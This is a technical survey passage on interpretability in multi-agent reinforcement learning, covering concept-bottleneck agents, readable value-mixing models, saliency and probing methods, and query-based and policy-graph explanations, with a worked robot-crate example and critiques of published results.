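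The main weakness is leakage, which occurs when a concept's value carries information that its name does not cover. Suppose "signal perceived" is a number between 0 and 1, and g produces 0.91 when the crate is on the left and 0.97 when it is on the right. A reader would take both as "yes", but f could use the difference to choose a direction. One remedy is to represent unnamed information separately. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a single-agent model with supervised concepts, a "residual" for everything else, and a training penalty that discourages overlap between the two. This makes the named concepts more likely to match their names, but part of each decision may depend on the residual, which nobody can interpret.

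### What editing concepts revealed about teams

Grupen and colleagues brought concept bottlenecks to multi-agent learning in 2022, and Grupen's dissertation describes the experiments in full. Their agents had supervised concepts, such as each agent's position and orientation and whether it was carrying a tomato, a dish or soup. The concept layer led directly to an action instead of a Q-value. Training minimised

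L = L_RL + λ L_C

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, L_C is the error in the concepts, and λ sets how much that error counts.

In one game, two agents cooked tomato soup in a kitchen with a full set of ingredients and tools on each side. They could succeed by working together or separately, and the reward alone did not show which they were doing. Grupen overwrote all the information about the teammate in each agent's concept layer and measured the change in reward. The reward collapsed for a team in which one agent fetched tomatoes and the other carried dishes, but it did not fall for a team whose agents worked on opposite sides of the kitchen. In a kitchen with a barrier, where the agents had to pass items across, the reward dropped to nearly zero for every trained policy.

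Overwriting one concept at a time showed that the coordinating agents relied almost entirely on which way the teammate was facing. A fixed replacement value might have broken the policy simply because the network had never seen it, so Grupen repeated the test with both common and rare orientations. The reward fell in both cases, which makes the finding more credible, though a familiar orientation can still contradict the rest of the scene. When Grupen trained new agents without the orientation concept, they came to rely on whether the teammate was holding soup.

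The same technique can be used to find lazy agents, which contribute nothing to the team. The experimenter overwrites an agent's concepts about itself and counts the agent as lazy if the team's reward stays the same. In the crate team, however, overwriting C's concepts does not change the reward in runs where B arrives, so C would be counted as lazy even though it is a reserve. The test for coordination has a similar gap. B responds to the signal and does not perceive A, so overwriting a concept called "A's position" would wrongly suggest that B works alone. The results of both tests depend on which runs and concepts the experimenter includes.

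In a capture-the-flag game, edits during training helped explain a sudden rise in one team's reward. One agent did worse only after edits concerning itself, its own flag and the opposing attacker, suggesting it was a defender. Its partner did worse after edits concerning either flag or any other player, suggesting it was an attacker. Grupen observed behaviour consistent with these roles.

Grupen also tested for leakage in a game where agents harvest fruit and clean a river. He replaced every concept estimate with the true value from the simulator, which removes any extra information hidden in the estimates. The reward fell only slightly, so there was probably little leakage in that game. The readable layer did not reduce performance when λ was 0.5 or less. The reward declined when λ was above 0.75, and fell to zero at 5 or more in all but the simplest kitchen.

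The drawback is that someone has to know in advance which concepts matter, and the simulator has to supply their true values. Grupen leaves learning the concepts automatically to future work, and two later models were designed to do this.

### CMQ: concepts in the team's value

Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed the concepts in the mixing network, which combines the agents' Q-values during training. Their model, CMQ, computes the team's value in four steps:

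1. Each agent computes its own Q-value from its history, as in QMIX.
2. For each of 16 concepts, the mixing network turns the global state s into two vectors, one for the concept being active and one for it being inactive. From the two vectors it computes pₖ, the probability that concept k is active.
3. Two sets of weights, which also depend on the state, combine the agents' Q-values into an "active" value Q̃ₖ⁺ and an "inactive" value Q̃ₖ⁻. The concept's value is Q̂ₖ = pₖQ̃ₖ⁺ + (1 − pₖ)Q̃ₖ⁻.
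4. An attention mechanism compares each concept with the state and gives it a credit αₖ. The team's value is Q_tot = Σ αₖQ̂ₖ + f(s), where f(s) is an offset that depends only on the state.

In practice, the concepts are discovered, although Ge and colleagues call them supervised. The loss they state contains only the error in the predicted team value, with no term for correct concepts, and they later describe the structure as emerging "without supervision".

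The probabilities, weights and credits in the formula depend on the state but not on the agents' actions, so in any given state the formula reduces to a weighted sum of the agents' Q-values plus an offset. The concepts determine the weights, which can differ between states. However, the concepts cannot express that, within a single state, C's choice matters only if B stays away.

Editing concepts is also less useful here than in Grupen's agents. In Ge and colleagues' example, an expert corrects a concept's probability from 0.1 to 1 at run time. This changes the estimated value of the team's joint action but not what any agent does, because after training each agent acts on its own Q-value, without the mixing network. An edit could still help diagnose a poor value estimate or guide further training, but Ge and colleagues report no measurements of its effect.

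### ELV: concepts in each agent

Sun and colleagues put discovered concepts back inside the agents. Their model, ELV, computes an agent's Q-value as follows:

1. A recurrent network updates the history summary hᵢ, which has 64 numbers, from the new observation and the agent's last action.
2. Each of 16 concept slots turns hᵢ into a presence vector c⁺ and an absence vector c⁻. A scoring function shared by all slots computes the presence probability p, and the concept vector is c = pc⁺ + (1 − p)c⁻.
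3. A variational encoder takes the concept vectors of all agents and compresses them into a shared context z of 32 numbers. "Variational" means that it produces a probability distribution for z instead of a single value. During training, a decoder has to reconstruct the global state from z.
4. Each concept receives a first-order weight αₖ, according to how well it matches z. The weights of an agent's concepts sum to one.
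5. Each concept also receives a pairwise weight βₖ. The model pairs the concept with every concept of the other agents, scores each pair against z, adds up the scores and normalises them.
6. The agent's value is linear in the weighted concepts: Qᵢ = w(Σ (αₖ + βₖ)cₖ) + b.

QMIX or VDN then combines the agents' values during training. Two additional tasks shape the concepts. A decoder must recover the agent's observation from them, and a predictor must forecast the next concepts. The predictor's error gives agents a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, which fades over the course of training.

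Because the last step is linear, one can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to an action's value. That amount is (αₖ + βₖ) times the product of the concept vector and the action's row of w. The attention weights αₖ and βₖ are the same for every action, so they cannot by themselves explain why B pushed instead of waiting. That requires comparing how much each concept adds to the value of pushing and to the value of waiting. A concept with a large weight may add the same amount to both and so play no direct part in the choice.

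Despite being called a bottleneck, the concept layer is also four times as wide as the summary it comes from, with 16 slots of 16 numbers each, or 256 in total. The weighted sum in the last step reduces these to 16 numbers, but they mix all the concepts and have no names. Leakage is therefore a serious possibility. Sun and colleagues discuss it as a known problem but report no test for it in ELV.

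### Do ELV's agents have to communicate?

Agents using ELV need their teammates' concepts at execution, although Sun and colleagues present ELV as a method of centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents act on local observations. The pairwise weights depend on the teammates' concepts. So does the context z, which Sun and colleagues state that the agents infer from all agents' concepts at execution too. B therefore cannot compute its Q-values until A and C have sent their concepts. With the published settings, that means 256 numbers per robot at every step, or a compressed version of them.

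This would change the explanation of B's behaviour in the crate team. B could learn from A's concepts that A had found the crate, without perceiving the signal. Someone who examined only B's observations would find no reason for B to move.

It also affects the comparison with other methods, because agents trained with QMIX or VDN receive no such messages. Sun and colleagues reduced how far agents could see in a foraging game. ELV's final returns were similar whether the agents saw 2, 4 or 8 cells in each direction. MA²E, a method that infers missing information from an agent's own view, did substantially worse at 2 and 4 cells and about equally well at 8. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the concept representation, but access to teammates' information would produce the same pattern, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

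### Do the discovered concepts mean what their labels say?

Sun and colleagues named ELV's slots according to how strongly each slot affects each part of the reconstructed observation. They matched every part to a different slot so that the total strength across the matched pairs was as high as possible. In a StarCraft II battle of three units against five, this gave labels such as "enemy 3" or "own state" to 11 of the 16 slots. The matching would produce 11 labels even if every slot mixed information from all parts of the observation, but their heatmap of the strengths shows distinct blocks, which is evidence against such mixing. However, the labels describe what the decoder recovers from a slot, and the slot may contribute something else to the Q-value.

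The best evidence comes from editing. Sun and colleagues fixed one slot's presence probability at 0 or 1 and let the team fight ten battles. Without edits the team won every battle. The table gives the results for nine of the labelled slots:

| Label of the edited slot | Win rate, probability fixed at 0 | Win rate, probability fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Enemy 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
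| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Enemy 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Movement direction | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Several slots clearly matter to the policy. The smaller differences mean little with ten battles each, since a team that wins 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of winning all ten. The two teammate slots matter least, which is odd for a model designed for coordination.

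The results do not show that the labels are correct. All five enemies were of the same type, yet the slots for enemies 1 and 3 mattered far more than those for enemies 4 and 5. Perhaps the team depended on handling enemies 1 and 3 well, or perhaps their slots carried other information. Win rates cannot distinguish between these possibilities. A more direct test would be to edit the "enemy 3" slot and check whether the agents change only how they treat enemy 3.

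Sun and colleagues followed the "enemy 1" slot of one agent through a whole battle. The slot's activation fell as that enemy moved away, rose again when it came near, and dropped sharply when it died. This supports the label, but the evidence comes from one slot in one battle.

A slot can also keep passing information to the Q-value after an edit sets its presence probability to 0, because the edit selects the absence vector, which is itself computed from the agent's history.

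### Readable team values

The other approach leaves the agents' networks opaque and makes the combination of their values readable. These models aim to satisfy the individual-global-max condition (IGM), which links the team's best joint action to each agent's own best action:

argmax Q_tot(τ, u) = (argmax Q₁(τ₁, u₁), …, argmax Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ))

VDN's sum and QMIX's monotonic mixing both satisfy it, which is why their agents can choose by their own values alone.

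The individual values still need not measure an agent's worth, and in VDN's sum they are not even uniquely determined. Adding 100 to all of A's values and subtracting 100 from all of B's would leave the team's value and every robot's choice of action unchanged, but it would make A look far more valuable than B.

*MIXRTs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) combines a readable team value with readable agents. Each agent's Q-values come from soft decision trees, and a linear formula mixes the values of all agents. Each soft node uses all the inputs and a memory of the previous step to calculate the probability of going left, and the output weights all the leaves by their probabilities. If the first node of B's tree gives 0.6 to the left, the right half of the tree still has a weight of 0.4, so the most probable path only partly explains B's action. The trees performed competitively with QMIX and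 similar methods, and found very good policies on easy tasks. Because the mixing is linear, however, the credits can show only how much each agent counts separately.

Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA²Q*, added terms for pairs of agents:

Q_tot = f₀(s) + Σ αᵢfᵢ(Qᵢ) + Σ αᵢⱼfᵢⱼ(Qᵢ, Qⱼ)

Each f is a small learned function of one or two values, so a person can plot it as a curve or a surface. The credits α come from an attention mechanism. The model could include terms for three or more agents, but Liu and colleagues stopped at pairs because models with terms for larger groups are widely considered unreadable. Stopping at pairs also keeps the number of terms manageable. Ten agents require 55 terms for individuals and pairs, compared with 1,023 for all possible groups.

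NA²Q also produces masks that are meant to show which parts of its observation an agent attends to. The training loss for these masks rewards reconstructing the observation from few inputs, but does not require the highlighted inputs to determine the action.

### The crate team needs a term for three

The crate team shows what a limit of two leaves out. Let A, B and C equal 1 if the robot takes part and 0 if it stays away. The team's reward is then exactly

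R = 12·AB + 6·AC − 6·ABC

The first two terms are the rewards for A with B and for A with C. The last term removes the 6 points that C would otherwise add when B is also present.

A sum of separate values fails here as it did for A and B alone, this time because C would always have to add the same amount. Pairs are not enough either. The table compares the true rewards with the closest possible fits (those with the smallest squared error), assuming that all eight cases are equally common:

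| Robots taking part | True reward | Best sum of separate values | Best fit with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3 | −0.75 |
| A | 0 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 12 | 9 | 11.25 |
| A and C | 6 | 6 | 5.25 |
| B and C | 0 | 3 | −0.75 |
| A, B and C | 12 | 10.5 | 12.75 |

In the sum, C is always worth 1.5 points. In the pairwise fit, C adds 4.5 to A alone and 1.5 to A and B together. This fit captures that C matters more when B is missing, but it also assigns C a contribution in runs where C makes no difference. No choice of pairwise functions can do better, because each robot has only two options here. The errors are small enough that the robots might still act well, but an engineer who wanted to know whether C is purely a reserve would get the wrong answer.

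Even the exact formula needs careful reading, because its coefficients depend on what counts as zero. The formula above codes taking part as 1 and staying away as 0, and A has no term of its own. If staying away is coded as −1 instead, the same eight rewards give A a separate coefficient of 3.75. The coefficients then describe averages over all the cases, rather than what happens as robots join an empty team. In a trained model, the inputs are Q-values, and training does not fix a natural zero for them.

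### Interactions of higher order

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, wanted to include larger groups without a separate function for every group. Their model, QCoFr, builds the team's value from continued fractions, which are fractions nested inside fractions:

Q̂ = 1 / (w₁Q + 1 / (w₂Q + … + 1 / (w_dQ)))

Here Q is the list of all agents' Q-values, and each wQ is a weighted sum of them. The team's value is the sum of several such fractions, each multiplied by a credit. Each layer needs one weight per agent, so the number of weights grows in proportion to the size of the team. Xu and colleagues expand the fractions into products of Q-values and read the coefficient of each product as the contribution of the agents in it. They argue that a fraction with d layers captures interactions among up to d agents. If so, three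 layers would allow the missing term for A, B and C.

A small example casts doubt on this reading. With one layer, two agents (A and B) and weights of 1, the result is 1/2 when both Q-values are 1. Raising A's value to 2 lowers the result to 1/3, and raising B's value to 2 as well lowers it to 1/4. A's effect depends on B's value, so a single layer is not free of interactions. Xu and colleagues constrain each layer's output to be positive in order to guarantee IGM, but the example shows that a positive output can still fall when an agent's value rises, so the formula as published does not ensure the condition. In their test on three StarCraft maps, QCoFr did about as well or slightly better without the constraint.

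The experiments suggest that modelling interactions helps. A version in which each fraction received only one agent's value did much worse, especially in a battle of six units against eight. Two layers outperformed one on two other maps, and six layers worked best in the six-against-eight battle. Adding layers beyond the best number reduced performance, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

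A model that takes little compute can still be hard to read. Five agents can form 30 different groups of one to four members, and eight agents can form 246 groups of one to six. For a battle of five units against six, Xu and colleagues showed all the scores for individuals and pairs in a two-layer model, but only the top five groups in a four-layer model.

These scores also varied with the model. With two layers, the highest-scoring pairs were agents 3 and 4 (3.884) and agents 3 and 5 (3.339), which were attacking the same enemy. Agent 1, which had retreated with low health, scored 0.552. With four layers, the highest-scoring group was agents 1, 3 and 4. These results do not contradict each other, because the two models were playing different battles, but they show that a group's score describes one model at one moment and is not a stable fact about the team. Methods based on Shapley values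 aim to measure contribution more directly by comparing what different groups achieve.

### Scores on the benchmarks

The recent models share three test environments. In level-based foraging, agents move around a grid collecting food, and their combined skill levels must be high enough to collect each item. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) gives each agent control of one unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI. SMACv2 randomises the units and their starting positions, so agents cannot rely on memorised openings. Each paper used five random seeds and reported most results as learning curves.

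| Model and main baselines | Level-based foraging | SMAC | SMACv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMQ (Ge and colleagues), against VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, QPLEX, CDS and SHAQ | Higher returns with 3 agents and 3 food items | Equal on an easy map; average win rate nearly 20% higher on the hardest maps, but not the best on every map | Not tested |
| QCoFr (Xu and colleagues), against VDN, QMIX, QPLEX, CDS, SHAQ, GoMARL, ReBorn and NA²Q | Similar to the best baselines | Best on almost all of six maps | Better than the baselines on three maps with 5 units a side |
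| ELV (Sun and colleagues), against VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, QPLEX, CDS, SHAQ, ReBorn, MA²E and NA²Q | Higher returns on both tasks | 100% on six easier maps; highest win rates on the hardest maps | Highest win rates throughout, with the largest lead on maps with 10 units a side |

These results add to the evidence that a readable component need not reduce performance. The most striking comparison uses VDN, which simply adds up the agents' values. On two of the hardest maps, ordinary VDN won almost no battles, while VDN with ELV's agents had high win rates.

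It is less clear that ELV's performance comes from its readable parts, because its agents also share information and receive the exploration bonus. When Sun and colleagues removed the bonus, performance dropped sharply on the map with eight units against nine. Reducing the number of slots from 16 to 8 would leave a person less to read, but it clearly hurt performance on the same map.

None of the three papers compares its model with the other two. Yuanyang Zhu and Chunlin Chen of Nanjing University co-wrote all three, as well as the MIXRTs and NA²Q papers, so independent tests would be valuable.

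### Was readability measured?

Researchers mostly illustrated readability with examples and did not measure it. Ge and colleagues plotted one randomly selected concept over a single battle. One unit's contribution was high while it was under attack and became strongly negative after it died. They interpreted this as a meaningful pattern, but a dead unit can't make choices, so it is unclear what the negative number measures. Xu and colleagues' evidence also consists of selected moments in which the scores fit what the units were doing. Neither group counted how often the scores did not fit.

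ELV's edits and Grupen's are stronger evidence because they measure what happens when a concept changes. But they test whether a concept affects behaviour, not whether a person who reads the concepts understands the team. Liu and colleagues included a user study for MIXRTs, the only one of these models to have one. For the crate team, a suitable test would be to show engineers the concepts or coefficients and ask them to predict what C will do and what the team will earn in a run where B does not arrive.

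## Explaining why an agent acted as it did

Decision trees and concept layers make a policy readable by changing it. This is often not an option because the team is already trained and its owner wants to keep the networks that work. An engineer must instead explain particular decisions after the agents make them. When robot B sets off for the crate, she can examine what B's network computed or look up what B did in similar situations. If the agents are language models, she can also read the reasons they give. Each of these methods can produce a convincing but wrong explanation.

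### Which inputs mattered

A saliency method scores each input by its influence on a decision. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. Perturbation methods remove or replace an input and run the network again. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) attributes this distinction to Greydanus and colleagues.

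The two kinds of score can disagree. Suppose B moves when its Q-value for moving exceeds its Q-value for staying, and the difference m depends on the strength s of A's signal, from 0 to 1:

m(s) = −1 + 4 × min(1, 2s)

At a strength of 0.9, m is 3 and B moves. Any strength above 0.5 counts as a full signal, so a slightly weaker one would make no difference. The gradient is therefore zero, and the signal looks irrelevant. Perturbation gives the right answer here, since setting s to 0 lowers m to −1 and B stays. But perturbation can fail when B has two receivers and either one is enough. Removing them one at a time changes nothing, so both score zero, although B would not have moved if both had been removed.

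The choice of replacement also matters because an unfamiliar value can by itself disturb a network, as with Grupen's edits to concept layers. The scores have to cover B's whole history, because the signal may have come several steps earlier.

In some teams, each agent's network receives messages from its neighbours, and an explanation can score these links instead of sensor readings. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) studies such networks. It is motivated in part by a user study of robot navigation by Brandao and colleagues, in which people wanted explanations to identify the critical agents, the affected agents and the influences between them. A list of one agent's most important sensor readings would not provide this information.

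### Two objections to saliency

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues raised the best-known objection in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a study of image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the saliency maps before and after. An explanation of what a network has learned should change drastically when the learned weights are removed. Some methods produced nearly the same map because they mostly traced outlines in the image, much as an edge detector would. A map can therefore look sensible to a person but contain almost no information about the network.

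Researchers have used saliency maps to argue that reinforcement learning agents in Atari games attend to particular objects for particular reasons. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen derived predictions from such arguments, changed the games to test them, and found that the agents often did not respond as predicted.

Neither result rules out saliency altogether. Plain gradients did respond to the random weights, so the first test separates better methods from worse ones. The second result still allows saliency to be used as a source of hypotheses, as the paper's title suggests. If the map highlights B's signal, the engineer can block the signal in a simulator and check whether B stays. This is much easier for a robot with a few meaningful inputs than for a network that takes in thousands of pixels. Poupart and colleagues, who favour methods of this kind, concede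 that saliency maps have inherent shortcomings and that post-hoc methods often yield measures with little predictive power. They call for standard evaluation protocols, but nobody has a set of known correct explanations to evaluate against.

### Inside the network

Saliency treats the network as a path from inputs to outputs. Poupart and colleagues propose examining the steps between, with techniques that researchers developed mainly for image and language models:

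- **Probes** are simple models that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity. A probe might predict from B's activations whether A is at the crate.
- **Sparse autoencoders** re-express this activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning.
- **Circuit analysis** looks for the connected parts of a network that carry out a particular computation.

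A successful probe shows that information is present in an agent's network, but the agent may not use it. B's network may encode A's position, inferred from the signal, without this affecting B's actions. Activation patching is a stronger test of use. The engineer records the activity of one part of the network in a run with the signal, then inserts it into a run without the signal. If B now sets off, that part carries the signal's effect.

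Poupart and colleagues suggest several ways to analyse the networks behind team policies. Probes could track when abilities appear or disappear during training. Circuit analysis could separate the part of a network that selects actions from the part that estimates values. Sparse autoencoders, or a factorisation of the positive weights in QMIX's mixing network, might group similar agents. The paper reports no experiments, and its evidence comes mostly from other kinds of network, including the chess program AlphaZero, so it is still only a reasonable guess that these techniques would work on team policies.

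A recent method with a similar aim belongs largely with the interpretable models. In *Interpreting multi-agent reinforcement learning decisions via key feature activation*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) represent an agent's states and actions as vectors and connect them through readable linear combinations. This mapping replaces the usual opaque path to a decision, so the method produces new policies. Li and colleagues report that these policies outperformed the original networks in simulation. That is a good reason to use them, but their explanations don't apply to a team already running on other networks.

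### Questions about recorded behaviour

Another approach answers questions from records of what the agents did, without examining the networks' internals. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a single-agent method by Hayes and Shah to centralised policies, which choose the whole team's joint action from the joint state. A user supplies predicates, which are yes-or-no features such as "robot 1 detects the victim". The method uses these to convert each recorded state into an abstract state, a list of the predicates' values, and counts how often one abstract state follows another. One search-and-rescue task with three robots and six predicates produced 63 abstract states and 577 transitions.

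To answer "When do these agents do this action?", the method proceeds as follows:

1. Collect the abstract states in which the agents sometimes take the action. These are the targets.
2. Collect all other abstract states as non-targets.
3. Find a short logical formula that is true of the targets and false of the non-targets, with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm. This algorithm repeatedly merges cases that differ in one feature and drops that feature.
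4. Insert the formula into a sentence template.

Answering "Why don't the agents take this action here?" requires comparing the queried state with the states in which they do take it. Answering "What do the agents do under these conditions?" only requires counting the actions in matching states, without a formula.

The procedure runs slowly and picks up irrelevant conditions when applied directly to a team. One answer was that a drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a ground robot does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue. Boggess and colleagues therefore added relevance filters, which keep only the agents, features and joint actions that matter according to domain knowledge.

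The filters greatly reduce computation. In the worst case, the work grows roughly as 3 to the power of the number of yes-or-no variables. Three robots with six predicates each give 18 variables, and 3^18 is about 387 million. Keeping only the two predicates about the victim leaves six variables, and 3^6 is 729. With four robots, the unfiltered method failed to answer a "When" question within an hour, while the filtered one took 31 milliseconds. In a simulated warehouse with 19 robots, the filtered method took 3.9 seconds.

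Part of the explanation is also supplied by hand. The filter for a rescue specifies that a drone and a ground robot must cooperate, so the explanation mentions cooperation because someone wrote it into the filter, not because the method discovered it in the policy. This still helps an operator who doesn't know the rules of the task.

### Questions about order

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, extended the approach to plans. A user might ask why robots I and II don't remove an obstacle before robot II fights a fire alone. The method translates the plan into a formula of temporal logic:

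P>0 [ ◇(τ₁ ∧ ◇(τ₂ ∧ …)) ]

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are tasks with their assigned robots, ◇ means "eventually", and P>0 means "with a probability above zero". A program called a model checker then searches the abstract model for a path that satisfies the formula.

If the method finds none, the records may be incomplete, so it runs the policy again from states where the plan was already partly fulfilled, preferring states with few samples. In the experiments it added ten such runs of up to 50 steps. If the plan still fails, the method explains the first failed task, changes the plan just enough to fix that failure, and repeats this until the plan works. An explanation might be that the fire has to be dealt with before the obstacle, and that robot I needs robot III's help with the victim.

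Either answer from Boggess and colleagues' algorithm can be wrong, although they state that a "yes" means the plan is possible under the policy and that otherwise the explanations are correct and complete. Ten extra runs cannot prove that something never happens, and elsewhere they say only that a plan is infeasible "with high probability". A "yes" can be wrong if the abstract states omit something important. Two runs may pass through the same abstract state with the robots in different places, and joining the start of one run to the end of the other may produce a path the team could never follow.

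### Teams without a shared clock

Both of these methods assume a central policy. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (AAAI 2026), by the same researchers, covers agents that act separately. Such agents have no common clock, so the order of two tasks may be unknown. The paper represents the order of tasks with a Hasse diagram, a graph that shows only the parts of the order that are certain.

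Suppose A finds the crate and then delivers it with B, and B recharges its battery before the delivery. The algorithm builds the diagram in four steps:

1. Extract each robot's own sequence of completed tasks. A has "find, deliver" and B has "recharge, deliver".
2. Create one node per task and label it with every robot that took part. "Deliver" gets the label "A, B", which records the cooperation.
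3. Draw an arrow from each task to the next one in the same robot's sequence.
4. Remove arrows that other arrows already imply.

The result has arrows from "find" and "recharge" to "deliver", and none between "find" and "recharge". Either could have come first.

For a "When" question, the method gathers diagrams from many runs and looks for a formula that separates the queried task from the rest, as before. The new step is to assume that tasks with no fixed order relative to the queried one may be preconditions, and to report them with the word "may". "When do A and B deliver the crate?" would give "find" and "recharge" as tasks that must happen first. "When does B recharge?" could give the answer that A may need to find the crate first, although the two tasks are unrelated. "May" can therefore refer to either a possible precondition or an irrelevant task that happened at an unknown time.

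Answers to "why not" questions compare the user's conditions with runs in which the agents completed the task. Answers to "what" questions list the tasks that come directly after the queried one as certain, and tasks without a fixed order as possible.

The experiments covered search and rescue, foraging, a warehouse, and a maze where some agents must stand on pressure plates to open doors for others. Agents were trained with either SEAC, which shares information among them during training, or IA2C, which trains each one independently. IA2C did not converge in the largest foraging and warehouse settings, so these tests used smaller ones. Processing 100 runs took less than a second in every domain.

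In the largest settings, the diagrams had 7 to 20 nodes, compared with 265 to 1,274 for a baseline that drew a separate graph for each agent. But each diagram covers only one run, while the baseline's graphs cover all 100. In search and rescue with nine robots, the 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so a diagram that summarizes a run compactly does not necessarily summarize the policy. Answers can also become unwieldy. In the warehouse, with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "When" question listed 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

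### What the user studies measured

In all of these studies, participants read an explanation or summary and then answered questions about the robots, such as whether a robot would rescue a victim on a new map. Every participant used both the new method and a baseline.

| Material | Participants | Correct with the new method | Correct with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about decisions, central policy | 116 | 5.2 of 6 | 2.3 of 6 |
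| Answers about plans, central policy | 88 | 3.1 of 4 | 0.6 of 4 |
| Summaries, separate policies | 20 | 4.25 of 6 | 3.1 of 6 |

Another study, with 21 people, tested answers about separate policies. For each method, participants answered two "When", two "Why not" and two "What" questions. They did significantly better with the new method on all three types, and rated it higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust. The scenario had only four robots and four tasks, so the result may not hold for an answer with 153 conditions.

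The baselines were weak. In the study of plans, the baseline explained only the first failure, and Boggess and colleagues note that participants could not answer one of the example questions without an explanation of the second. The large gap shows that people use the extra information when they get it. The studies did not test whether the conditions in an explanation were the ones the agents' networks respond to, and a formula can predict behaviour very well even when its conditions are not.

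### A condition that predicts B's behaviour but is not its reason

Suppose B waits beside the crate and only has to decide whether to lift. A stands on the far side, where B cannot perceive it. B's rule is to lift if it has perceived A's signal and its battery is charged. The engineer, who doesn't know this rule, asks when B lifts and chooses three predicates: "A is at the crate", "B's battery is charged" and "C is at the crate".

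Her log contains 1,000 moments:

| A at the crate | B's battery charged | Moments | B lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 392 |
| Yes | No | 200 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 300 | 0 |
| No | No | 100 | 0 |

B sometimes lifts with C present and sometimes without, so the algorithm merges the two cases and drops C. The answer is "B lifts when A is at the crate and B's battery is charged". This answer is correct for 992 of the 1,000 moments. In the other eight, interference kept the signal from reaching B.

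Yet A's position cannot be B's reason, because B has no access to it. The formula works because A signals whenever it reaches the crate. Two experiments with a charged battery separate the position from the signal:

| Experiment | The formula's prediction | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| A is at the crate, but the engineer blocks the signal | Lifts | Stays |
| A is away, but the engineer plays a recorded signal | Stays | Lifts |

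The formula is wrong both times. More data from normal operation would not have helped much, because A's presence and the signal nearly always occur together there.

Adding the predicate "B has perceived the signal" helps only because the log includes the eight failures. Without them, "A at the crate and battery charged" and "signal perceived and battery charged" would fit the log equally well. The failures rule out any formula that omits the signal. To establish that A's presence isn't also needed, the engineer still has to play the recorded signal or exclude from the start everything that B cannot perceive.

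The original answer, "A was there", does name a cause of the lift, because if A had stayed away, there would have been no signal and B would not have lifted. That answer may be more useful to an operator who wants to know how the team works, but it misleads an engineer who has to repair B, because she would look for a fault in B's perception of A when B does not perceive A at all.

This problem does not arise in the same way for Boggess and colleagues' centralised policies, which take every agent's state as input, but it matters for separate policies. The features in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* record which tasks the team has completed and who completed them, and domain knowledge determines which features are relevant. The algorithm does not require that the queried agent could have observed those features. In three of the four domains, agents saw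 only one cell in each direction, so an answer could easily cite a task completed out of the agent's sight. A simple safeguard would be to mark each condition as visible or invisible to that agent.

### Policy graphs

A policy graph also starts from predicates and recorded runs, but it keeps the probabilities. Each node is an abstract state, and each arrow is labelled with an action and the fraction of times the agent took that action and arrived in the next state. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* applied policy graphs to Overcooked, a game in which two agents put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it.

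Ten predicates described what each agent held, the state of the pot, the direction of the nearest objects and the partner's position. They allow 37,324,800 combinations, far more than the 1,500 recorded games per kitchen could cover. When the graph lacks a state, the method uses a state that differs in a single predicate, if the graph contains one.

To say what an agent will do in a set of states X, the method averages over the recorded states in the set:

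P(a | X) = Σ P(a | s) P(s) / Σ P(s)

For "When do you do this?", it lists the states in which the action is the most frequent choice. For "Why didn't you do this?", it finds similar states in which the agent usually does take the action and reports how their predicates differ. According to the paper, this last answer is "arguably not an explanation" but may help someone construct one.

Unlike a list of sentences, a policy graph can also be tested by having it play. At each step, a surrogate agent looks up the current state and picks an action from the graph. Over 500 test games per kitchen, surrogates that sampled actions in the recorded proportions consistently behaved like the original agents. Surrogates that always took the most frequent action beat the originals in two kitchens and failed in another. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Intention-aware policy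 graphs* that a higher score may be a sign of a different policy. As with extracted trees, it does not make the surrogate a better description of the original agent.

The test also showed that in most kitchens the surrogates did not need information about the partner. In one kitchen, the ingredients and the pot were on opposite sides of a counter, so the agents had to pass things across, and the surrogates did well only if they used the partner's position. Both agents in Overcooked receive each other's positions, so the partner's position could be a real reason for their actions. In B's case, a surrogate that used A's position would also score well because it would lift at the right moments, but A's position would not be B's reason for lifting.

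### From actions to intentions

People usually explain what someone does by citing a goal. "B moved because its battery was charged" is less helpful than "B moved in order to lift the crate". Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues added goals to policy graphs in two steps. A desire is a hypothesis that the user proposes, consisting of a set of states and an action to perform in them, such as lifting when beside the crate. The agent's intention to fulfil desire d from state s is the probability that it will get there and do so:

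I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)

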